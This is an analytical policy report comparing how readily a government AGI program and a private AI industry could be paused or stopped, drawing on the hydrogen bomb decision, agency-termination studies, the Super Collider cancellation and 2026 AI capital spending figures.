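# Would a State AGI Project Be Harder or Easier to Restrain Than a Private AI Industry?

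## What is being compared, and what it means to restrain AI development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several American companies are trying to build it with investors' money, and some people want the US government to build it instead, or to take over the companies. One objection is that such a program would create agencies and contractors with an interest in never stopping. The reply is that private investment already supports a larger lobby, and that a single program would at least put the power to order a pause in one place.

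A *state AGI project* here means a program to build AGI that a government funds, directs and has the legal power to end. Its staff may be officials or contractors. The alternative is the *private AI industry*, meaning the competing companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and the chip, cloud and data center firms that supply them.

The first definition excludes a government that only pays for AI, which is a customer, and one that can halt the work without funding or directing it, which is a regulator. A state project can still use contractors. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied on them heavily, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the project's plutonium reactors. A company that develops one model with both public and private money is harder to classify, because the government can cancel its contract and the company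 can continue with its investors' money. This counts as a state project only if the government's order to stop also applies to the privately funded work.

### From regulation to ownership

Few real arrangements are entirely state-run or entirely private. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (mid-2026) describes American policy as a staged escalation, in which the government first wants to see what the companies are doing, then to set conditions on it, then to build their work into its own operations, and takes them over outright only as a last stage, if at all.

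Reporting duties are the lightest form of restraint. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make developers share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The leading companies have since voluntarily let a Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. Reporting doesn't give officials the power to stop development, but they would probably need the information to use such a power well.

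A government can also set conditions on release. It can require tests before a model goes on sale, limit who may use it, or forbid the developer to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the United States, Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for companies to show the government a model before release. According to The Cairo Review, though, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access even though the order makes it voluntary, and in mid-2026 officials had Anthropic restrict access to a model called Fable 5.

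Contracts tie a company more closely to the government, which becomes a large customer with secrets to protect. At this stage a company might run classified development projects, work in secure facilities and get priority for chips and electricity. Its managers can still refuse government requests. Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified systems when it was in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over its refusal to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

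The government could also buy shares in the companies, an idea Trump raised in June 2026. Shares would entitle it to part of the profits and perhaps a vote, but would not by themselves let it shut a laboratory. A takeover, or "hard" nationalization, would give it that power, but would also cause disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property and the Constitution that no one could settle quickly. This is one reason The Cairo Review treats takeover as an option for a crisis.

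Some state control would never appear on such a list. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* imagines two officials visiting each leading laboratory to say that their bosses would like to follow its progress unofficially, and that they hope the arrangement never becomes official. The essay argues that existing export and security laws are broad enough that a company would be foolish to refuse. This is speculation by someone who admits to having no expertise in law or government, but it is a useful warning against judging the extent of state control from statutes alone.

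*Soft nationalization* means growing government control over AI companies that stay privately owned. The Cairo Review judges that it is "already underway" in the United States and will likely produce something like the defense industry, with private shareholders, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in an emergency. "Underway" may be a little strong, since the measures are mostly voluntary on paper and the same article describes the position after the June order as state access without formal state control. The Fable 5 episode is better evidence of soft nationalization because officials affected what a company could offer to the public.

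In China, too, the state can control AI companies without owning them. It can register models, allocate computing power, review a company's data practices and give informal instructions through the Communist Party, so it has less need to seize the companies. A seizure might also drive away the researchers who make them valuable.

Who owns an AI project matters less for restraint than who can order the work to stop. A state project and an independent private industry are the two clear cases, and most arrangements governments are likely to choose fall between them.

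### Where the idea of a state project comes from

The best-known forecast of a state AGI project is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It predicted that the US government would recognize AI's military importance and bring the leading companies' research into one national security effort by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner called this effort "the Project" and compared it to the Manhattan Project. He expected this because he thought no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies or be trusted to command it.

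A few months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made the idea the first of the 32 recommendations in its 2024 annual report. It said Congress should fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability (The Washington Times, 2024). The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

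The plan behind the slogan was mostly about purchasing. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon would also give the program a "DX rating", which gives a program's orders priority over its suppliers' other orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that in practice the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Whether it would be a state AGI project depends on those details. If the government could end only its own contracts, the companies would be free to continue, and the country would have a subsidized private race.

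Nationalization has also entered draft legislation, for nearly the opposite purpose. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create an Energy Department program to test advanced AI systems. According to the text on congress.wiki, the program would also develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The energy secretary would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn contains similar language, which The Cairo Review reads as an early sign of contingency planning rather than imminent policy. That seems right, since the clause only calls for options.

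The Commission wants a state program to get to AGI first, while the senators mention nationalization as a way to keep superintelligence from arriving unmanaged. Outside government the argument has become more heated. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. On the other side, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2026, treats such calls as the latest version of a demand made about every major technology. The motive for founding a program affects how easily it can be restrained, because a government that built its project to win a race would have to give up the project's whole purpose to pause it.

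The United States has no state AGI project as of early December 2026, though some official language could suggest otherwise. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026), and the government now has a Super Intelligence Force. The name follows from an order Trump signed in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The Force is a task force of officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its job is to coordinate federal policy, and it followed a voluntary accord under which AI companies largely police themselves.

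At its first official meeting in October, the task force adopted a charter, started a 120-day clock for deciding how the government should handle the technology, and agreed to commission a report on AI risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules. One member, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. On the range above, these measures all fall under reporting duties.

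The closest thing to a federal AI program is the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects. The official site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes it as an AI-for-science effort of 15 agencies. Because its purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research, ending it would not affect the companies' work on AGI.

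The private AI industry has a record to examine, but no American state AGI project exists. Any claim about how one would behave is therefore an inference from other government programs and from how officials now treat the private companies.

### Kinds of restraint

In this report, *restraint* means any binding limit on developing or releasing AI. This excludes a company's own decision to be careful, which the company can reverse. Binding limits differ considerably in what they stop, and an arrangement that makes one kind of restraint easy may do nothing to help with another.

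The mildest restraint is to delay a model's release. The developer can still use the model, share it with others, and keep working on its successor. Anthropic, for example, chose not to offer Mythos to the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Even so, reports in early June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review.

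A *recall* is an order to withdraw a model already released. It need not affect training, the long and expensive computation that produces new models. A recall works only while the developer keeps the model on its own machines or its cloud provider's. Once outsiders have downloaded the weights, there is no practical way to get every copy back.

Release delays and recalls hurt a company because it needs to sell its models. They would have little effect on a state project that built models only for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Restraints on such a project have to apply earlier, to training.

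A capability cap partly restrains AI development by letting developers train and sell models up to a set level but no further. Defining that level is difficult, and so is knowing before or during training whether a model will exceed it.

A *pause* halts the training of more capable models until some condition is met, such as a safety test that developers can pass or an agreement with a rival country. Existing models stay in use. A permanent ban has no such condition. It matters who decides that the condition has been met, because the pause is likely to be short if the head of the program decides.

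The last kind of restraint is to end the work permanently. This would mean closing the program and dispersing its staff if the developer is a state project, or passing a law that forbids anyone to build such systems if the developers are private companies. These are not equivalent, because a government that closes its own project but leaves private companies running has stopped only one of several developers.

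### Four questions

"Harder or easier to restrain" covers several questions that can have different answers, and they are easier to consider separately.

1. **Who can give the order?** This depends on how many people must agree, how fast they can act, and whether one order covers all the work or only part of it.
2. **Who will oppose it?** Agencies, contractors, investors, employees and the politicians close to them may all lose something. They can fight the order before anyone gives it and work to reverse it afterwards.
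3. **Will people obey it, and can others see that they do?** Compliance and proof of compliance are separate problems. A rival company or government that would stop if everyone stopped needs to know that the machines are really idle.
4. **How long will it last?** Leaders change, budgets come round every year, and a rival's breakthrough can undo a decision overnight.

The answers to these questions can differ. Suppose a country does all its AGI work in one secret government laboratory, which the prime minister can halt with a phone call. She calls, and the machines are off the same day. No arrangement could do better on the first question. But the neighboring country cannot inspect a secret site, so its government assumes the halt is a trick and continues its own program. Later, a new prime minister takes office, hears from the laboratory's director that the neighbors are pulling ahead, and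 restarts the work with another phone call.

Now suppose that six companies do the same work and only an act of parliament can stop them. The companies fight the bill for two years and meanwhile train several more generations of models. After it passes, inspectors visit the data centers and publish their findings, so neighboring countries can check that the work has stopped. The new prime minister also wants to restart the work, but she needs a majority in parliament to do so.

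## The argument that a state program creates its own defenders

Critics who expect a state AGI project to resist restraint rely on four premises.

1. A large program creates agencies, contractors and congressional districts that depend on it.
2. Each of these has a lot to lose, so they organize better than the public, whose interest in safety is spread thinly over everyone.
3. They sit inside the process that decides the program's future.
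4. When danger appears they oppose restraint, and they usually win.

A *vested constituency* is the people and organizations who defend a program because their budgets, jobs or profits depend on it. The first three premises explain why such a constituency would fight a pause and why it would fight well. The fourth addresses whether it would win, with a claim about how such fights have gone in the past.

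One critic of an AI Manhattan Project, writing on a web forum, expects that a program founded to beat China would consist largely of subsidies to industry. The critic predicts that it would gain enough momentum to keep advancing the technology after the work became dangerous, and that it might continue in secret if people objected. As a precedent, the critic cites nuclear weapons, which the United States took very far on the advice of the physicist Edward Teller. A subsidy program is not quite a state AGI project, but the prediction is still a fair statement of the worry.

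### Concentrated interests

The second premise comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake get more than their share of political influence, because members of a large group are tempted to leave the work to each other. Suppose a contractor makes $500 million a year from a program, and a $5 million lobbying campaign would raise the program's chance of surviving the year by two percentage points. The campaign is worth $10 million to the contractor, twice its cost. A citizen who would be safer if the program stopped gets the same safety whether or not she campaigns, and her effort will hardly affect the result, so she and millions of others who agree with her stay home.

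This reasoning applies just as well to a private company that sells AI to the public, and the AI companies already have a large lobby. Olson's logic also implies that a state program will have organized opponents, because other agencies and contractors want the same money.

President Dwight Eisenhower gave the best-known warning about the first and third premises in January 1961, in a speech the National Archives publishes as *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. He said the United States had no permanent arms industry before the Cold War. By 1961, the defense establishment directly employed three and a half million people, and the country spent more on military security each year than the net income of all its corporations. He called this combination of military and arms industry the military-industrial complex, and said its influence was felt "in every city, every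 state house, every office of the Federal government". He warned that this influence could be harmful "whether sought or unsought", so the danger he described did not depend on a conspiracy.

Eisenhower's second warning, which is quoted less often, was that federal money was coming to dominate research and that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". This warning may be the more serious one for a state AGI project, because the people best able to recognize that a model is dangerous would mostly work for the program or depend on its grants.

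Eisenhower also believed that the country needed its arms industry. Still, according to the National Archives' introduction to the speech, he slowed the growth of defense spending despite pressure to build more, and his standing as a military leader gave him the credibility to do so. A president can therefore restrain a group with a vested interest. But Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, and most presidents, who lack such a record, might find it harder to tell generals that they have enough weapons.

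### The hydrogen bomb decision

The critics' main historical case began in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American physicists had been discussing a far more powerful weapon since 1942, a hydrogen bomb they called "the Super". It would use an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to ignite a fusion reaction in deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Its power had no natural upper limit, because a designer could always add more deuterium.

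President Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on September 23, 1949. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons program, and he wanted the United States to respond. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) said he believed his memorandum to the other commissioners had prompted the review of the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb.

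The Commission consulted its scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee (1949), who met on October 29 and 30 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, though they gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. Six wrote that it should never be produced, because the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors.

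This was a capability cap, since it would have stopped work on the next kind of bomb while work on ordinary atomic bombs continued. The advisers were not asking for a smaller program. In the same report, they urged the Commission to study new plants for making bomb material, intensify work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and start a project for producing neutrons. Los Alamos and the factories would therefore have had plenty of work under either decision.

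David Lilienthal (1949), the chairman, reported in *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman* that the commissioners then split three to two. He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth voted against developing the bomb "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to go ahead if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean argued that a public renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a possible monopoly and shake the confidence of Western Europe. Smyth argued that the president could reverse a decision not to build more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

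Advocates of the hydrogen bomb took their case beyond the Atomic Energy Commission. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, as campaigning vigorously for the weapon, and Teller tried to recruit scientists by warning that the Soviets might get far ahead. Lilienthal and the other commissioners told Truman that a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program for Congress, had just returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic for an immediate, top-priority program. They wrote that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project", although equally distinguished people disagreed. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed for a crash program. In a long letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, he said that his ideas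 owed something to conferences at Los Alamos, Argonne and Hanford, all sites of the program his committee oversaw.

According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also supported building the hydrogen bomb. They argued that the Soviets would not hesitate to pursue it and might see an American refusal as weakness and exploit it.

On January 31, 1950, Truman decided to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) told the public only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Officials had already asked whether a program to find out if the bomb was feasible would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that were to follow. They raised this question in the paper that led to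 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman also ordered on January 31. About five weeks later, in early March, Truman issued a secret order for an all-out effort, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

The new program soon had its own defenders. Truman had told the Commission to set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department, which gave the bomb's future user a say in how fast the Commission built it. In 1952 the acting defense secretary, William Foster, asked for a new review. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, he gave recent technical progress as the reason. Teller lobbied successfully for a second weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952 as a branch of Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley and still designs nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance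 in 1954, after an investigation in which his opposition to the bomb counted against him.

### What the Soviet test explains

This seems to fit the four premises well, and there is scholarly support for that reading. Ken Young and Warner Schilling drew on previously hidden interviews from the period with more than sixty participants for their book *Super Bomb*. The Saltzman Institute's *Ken Young and Warner Schilling Published in New Book Super Bomb* says the two scholars traced the conflict to the distinct interests of the organizations involved. Truman complained that he was "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

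The timing fits the argument less well. The weapons laboratories, the Joint Committee and Teller's enthusiasm for the Super all existed before the Soviet test, yet the project moved slowly from 1946 to 1949. The Nuclear Museum attributes this mainly to the scientists not knowing how to study the reaction in a laboratory. The Soviet test did not solve that problem, yet within five months the president had publicly committed the country to the bomb. If institutional interest had been enough to produce a crash program, it should have done so sooner.

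The participants' changes of mind are also hard to explain by where they worked. Galison and Bernstein found that most of the major figures took no consistent position. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, supported work on it again from 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. Lawrence joined them in opposing it in 1945 but campaigned for it in 1949, while running the same laboratory both times. Teller was the most consistent supporter, but he had insisted on working on the Super at Los Alamos when his superiors wanted him on the atomic bomb, so he seems to have been seeking institutional support for a weapon he already believed in rather than speaking for an institution.

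The fourth premise also assumes that insiders oppose restraint. In 1949 the program's official scientific advisers unanimously recommended restraint on the hydrogen bomb, and so did a majority of the commissioners who ran the program. Much of the pressure to build the bomb came from the armed forces and Congress, and it had supporters well outside the program. Time reported that people watching Truman's decision seemed "remarkably in agreement" that he should build it. One was the chemist Harold Urey, who was "very unhappy" to reach that conclusion but did not think the country should lose the arms race on purpose. They were thinking about more than the Soviet test. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* places the decision after a Communist coup in Eastern Europe and the Berlin blockade, both in 1948, and the Communist capture of Peking in early 1949. History Today concludes that Truman had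 little real doubt about what he would have to decide, with or without the pressure on him.

Still, the Soviet test left room for other responses. The advisers had proposed making more and better atomic bombs. All five commissioners, including the two who favored the Super, accepted that by 1956 building it might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than the same effort spent on ordinary bombs would. The test made some response almost unavoidable. Strauss, Teller, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs had one ready, and their campaign best explains why the response was the Super and why Truman had to choose so quickly. Their influence was real but smaller than the fourth premise needs, because without the Soviet bomb they would probably have kept losing.

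Secrecy also helped the hydrogen bomb's supporters. In Olson's theory, the public fails to organize because each member leaves the work to others, but in 1949 most of the public could not have organized at all, because the debate was largely classified. The General Advisory Committee asked the government to declassify enough about the bomb for a public statement, and many scientists complained that secrecy prevented discussion. A state AGI project would probably classify far more of its work than a company does, so people with an interest in safety might not learn that there was something to oppose.

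The case gives less support to the forum critic's idea that a program would continue in secret after a public halt. All five commissioners agreed that an all-out effort could not stay secret, partly because it needed the support of so many scientists. Truman's March order was secret, but it intensified a program he had already announced. Nobody ordered a halt, so the case can't show whether officials would have evaded one.

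The debate over the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, shows that a dangerous technology can be hard to give up for the same reason that it is dangerous. The government's scientific advisers opposed the Super because its destructive power had no limit, and its supporters wanted it, or feared a Soviet one, because of that power. Similarly, evidence that an AGI model could help an enemy do terrible harm would alarm the safety staff, but it would also persuade the generals that the other side must not build it first.

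### How often federal agencies end

One decision can't show that defenders "usually" win. Political scientists have counted how many federal agencies survive, which is a broader but indirect test.

Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count of how many government agencies die in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that 27 of the agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) puts this at 15 percent in fifty years. This low rate is weak evidence that public programs hardly ever die, because Kaufman's method missed any agency founded after 1923 and abolished before 1973. He also looked only at agencies in cabinet departments, which may be sturdier than others, and he admitted that his selection leaned heavily toward continuity.

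Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, fixed the first problem by following every agency he could find that the government created between 1946 and 1997. He used the government's manual, which lists abolished agencies in an appendix, and left out advisory bodies and offices too small for the manual. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

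| | Kaufman (1976) | Lewis (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies followed | Those in cabinet departments that existed in 1923 | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 |
| Period | 1923 to 1973 | 1946 to 1997 |
| Ended | 27, or about 15 percent | 251, or 59 percent |
| Main weakness | Misses agencies that were founded and abolished between the two dates | Counts some reorganizations as deaths |

Lewis also estimated what affects an agency's yearly risk of ending. The risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It more than tripled if one party had controlled both the White House and Congress when it created the agency and the other party then won both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order. Size, measured by budget, had no significant effect, although Lewis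 had expected large agencies to be harder to end, as the first premise would suggest.

Studies of other groups of agencies also find that agencies don't last forever. Boin and colleagues followed the 63 organizations that the federal government founded in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half were gone within 12 years, and 16 still existed in 2007. Those created by executive or departmental order lasted eight and a half years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. Private companies last about as long as the typical New Deal agency did. *The mortality of companies* (West, Bettencourt and Daepp, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms and reports that about half of any group disappeared within a decade, whatever their age. Glor (2013) compared published studies of organizational mortality and was surprised to find the highest average rate in the US federal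 government, with private companies second.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that a state program can be stopped, because an agency can end while its work continues. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, its location and some of its functions, even when its staff continued elsewhere. He acknowledged that Congress seldom gives up a function after taking it on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Lewis also found that the risk to agencies was more than twice as high in wartime, but he attributed this to presidents reorganizing the government to fight, which is not a form of restraint.

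The Atomic Energy Commission is the most relevant example. Congress abolished it in 1974 and divided its duties between two new agencies, but Los Alamos and Livermore went on designing hydrogen bombs. An AGI project that ended the same way would keep its computers under a new agency. So although Lewis's study refutes the claim that agencies are immortal, it leaves open whether a government can stop their work. The Bureau of Mines shows that it sometimes can. Congress eliminated the bureau and most of its functions in 1995, and more than a thousand people lost their jobs.

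Politicians may also hesitate for a reason unrelated to lobbying. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, start from the idea that abolishing an agency is irreversible and replacing it is expensive. A leader who is unsure whether a program is dangerous may therefore wait for more evidence. A pause that keeps the staff together is easier to reverse than a closure, and so perhaps easier to order, but it also leaves people with a stake in the program in place to argue for a restart.

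### Why Congress stopped the Super Collider

The usual example of a program whose work actually stopped is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the Energy Department was building south of Dallas, Texas. It would have been the most powerful in the world. Congress canceled it in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent more than $2 billion on it.

The collider had the defenders that the four premises predict. Texas alone paid for related research at about 100 universities in 34 states and Canada. In *Super Boondoggle*, a 1992 attack on the project, the libertarian Cato Institute complained of "a tremendous amount of special interest support" and of furious lobbying by the first President Bush's administration. The defenders won at first, defeating a 1991 attempt in the House to cancel the project by 251 votes to 165, according to the American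 Physical Society's *October 1993*.

Two years later the defenders lost, partly because they overplayed their position inside the process, which the third premise treats as an advantage. The collider's supporters on the appropriations committees kept its critics out of the conference where the House and Senate settled the energy budget, and then funded the collider in full. *Looking Back* (1993), a review by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), suggests that this may have destroyed any chance of saving the project, because ordinary members already resented the committees' power. In the key House vote, 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted were against the collider. A second conference then ended the project in two hours, according to AIP's *It's Over* (1993), even though its chief supporter, Senator Bennett Johnston, chaired the subcommittee in charge of its budget.

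Opponents had plenty to criticize in the project. Its estimated cost rose from a little over $4 billion to around $11 billion while Congress was under heavy pressure to cut the deficit. The Energy Department could not show that it had an accounting system that tracked the spending accurately. Planners had counted on $2.6 billion from Texas and foreign governments. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* reports that Texas had delivered $400 million by the time of the cancellation and that the foreign money never came. President Clinton gave the collider only moderate support, and few members of Congress could have explained what it was for.

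Cost alone probably doesn't explain the collider's cancellation. At a later APS discussion, one speaker said that other large physics projects had doubled in price during design and still got the money to finish. The space station had many of the same problems as the collider in 1993, but Congress kept it. According to AIP, this was because the station supported far more jobs in far more places. A spokesman for the collider said it had been big enough to attract attention but not big enough for the lost jobs to outweigh the savings. This supports the first premise, but contractors in many states protect a program only if there are enough of them.

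A state AGI project would share some of these weaknesses. It would be extremely expensive, since the government would pay for computing that investors now pay for, and officials could mismanage it as easily as they did the collider. If its money came through annual appropriations, Congress could refuse to fund it each year. The project proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2024 would be harder to cancel, because it would rely on multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Those companies have sites and suppliers across the country, which would make the project politically more like the space station.

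The larger difference is in what the two programs produce. The collider offered knowledge about particles, some years in the future, and no military rival was close to getting it first. An AGI project would produce useful models while it was still under way. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would use those models and would not want to lose them, and the project's supporters could cite competition with China.

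A program can be canceled despite rivalry with another country. The United States tried for nearly 15 years to build a nuclear-powered bomber. Carl Vinson, the long-serving chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was among its strongest supporters and believed that the Soviets were ahead. President Kennedy canceled it in March 1961, after about $1 billion had been spent with little prospect of a working aircraft. President Nixon ended the biological weapons program in 1969. But the bomber's supporters, like the collider's, were losing the argument over whether the project was worth the money. An AGI project would become most dangerous when its models were becoming most capable, and its defenders would then have better results to show Congress than the collider's ever did.

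## How large the private AI lobby is, and what it has won and lost

Even if a state AGI project would gather defenders, one could argue that AI already has them. Companies, investors and suppliers have put enormous sums into AI, and many of them would lose money if development paused. If these private defenders outnumber those a government program would create, and already prevent restraint, then the fear of vested interests is a poor reason to leave AI in private hands.

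The size of the investment is easy to establish, but how much of it goes into political efforts is harder to determine. Those efforts have had mixed results since 2024.

### Capital spending as a share of GDP

*Capital spending* is money spent on lasting assets such as data centers and chips, rather than on politics. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) adds up the 2026 plans that four big technology companies gave with their third-quarter results. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. The four spent more than $210 billion of that between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

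The fairest way to compare this with an old government program is as a share of GDP. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho 2025) puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of US GDP in its peak year, and NASA at 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo moon program. It converts these shares to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year, which implies a 2025 GDP of $30.5 trillion. If GDP has since grown by 5 percent in current dollars, a reasonable guess, it is about $32 trillion in 2026. The midpoint of the four companies' plans, $730 billion, is 2.3 percent of that.

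The four companies are spending nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP and nearly three times NASA's. A program with the Manhattan Project's peak share would cost about $128 billion a year today, and the companies spent far more than that in one quarter.

The 2.3 percent figure overstates American AI investment because it includes spending anywhere in the world and for any purpose. Amazon, for example, spent $79 billion in the third quarter, of which $51 billion went to its cloud division. A narrower measure from the research group Epoch AI counts data center construction and networking equipment inside the United States, plus spending on computers above the earlier trend. Using this measure, Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates AI investment at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

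| | Share of US GDP | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | Peak year |
| NASA in the Apollo years | 0.8% | Peak year, all of NASA's work |
| AI investment in the United States | about 0.8% | First quarter of 2026 |
| Four companies' capital spending | about 2.3% | Plans for 2026, worldwide and for all purposes |

Even by the narrow measure, private AI investment is twice the Manhattan Project's peak and level with NASA's. It has probably risen since, because the four companies' quarterly spending grew by more than half between the first quarter and the third. If AI investment inside the United States grew as fast, it would have been about 1.2 percent of GDP by the autumn. The claim that the private constituency is already larger than past state programs is therefore correct if size is measured by money.

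Money is an imperfect measure of political strength, though. Jobs in many districts protect a program in Congress, as happened with the space station in 1993. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its height, most of them at contractors. AI spending creates fewer such jobs per dollar, because American companies import much of their hardware from Taiwan and elsewhere, and a finished data center needs few people to run it.

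### Lenders, landlords and builders

The companies used to pay for nearly all of this out of their own income, but in 2026 they are turning to outside funding. Fitzgerald reports that the four had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) over the twelve months to September, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that a slightly larger group, which includes the software and cloud company Oracle, is on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than its operations bring in.

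Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a good example because it is one of the strongest. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending in the third quarter was 121 percent of its operating cash flow. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. The buyers now also have an interest in AI's growth, as do the many Americans whose retirement funds hold shares in the big technology companies.

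Chip makers, landlords and power companies depend on payments that AI companies have promised for later years. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031. About $924 billion of this is for future purchases, and most of the rest is for leases that haven't begun. Meta has arranged to provide 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas. Others will supply the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will pay to lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

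Electric utilities are exposed the longest because they build power plants and lines that take decades to pay off. If the data centers never use the electricity, other customers or the utility's shareholders have to cover the cost. Construction workers have a shorter but direct stake. Google says about 35 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure goes to data centers themselves, and the rest goes to servers and networking equipment.

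How much these groups would lose depends on the kind of restraint. Existing models would stay in use during a pause, so a data center that serves customers would still earn money, and an electrician wiring it would still get paid. A recall of a popular model could cost a cloud company more in the first month than a pause would. A pause could still hurt the companies later, because they are building for growth that they expect better models to bring. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years, which would be hard if AI stopped improving. Fitzgerald expects the four companies' capital spending to reach a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

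### Falling share prices

In the autumn of 2026, investors became less sure of all this, and AI shares fell. Fitzgerald notes that Amazon's third-quarter results disappointed Wall Street, even though the company said its cloud business could bring in a trillion dollars a year within a decade.

A fall like this could weaken the AI lobby. Companies that pay for data centers by selling stock get less for each share, and donors whose fortunes are in AI have less to give. Politicians may also become less willing to do favors for an industry that no longer seems to be making everyone richer. If companies canceled projects, AI would slow without any law, but this isn't restraint in the sense used here, because the companies could start again as soon as prices recovered.

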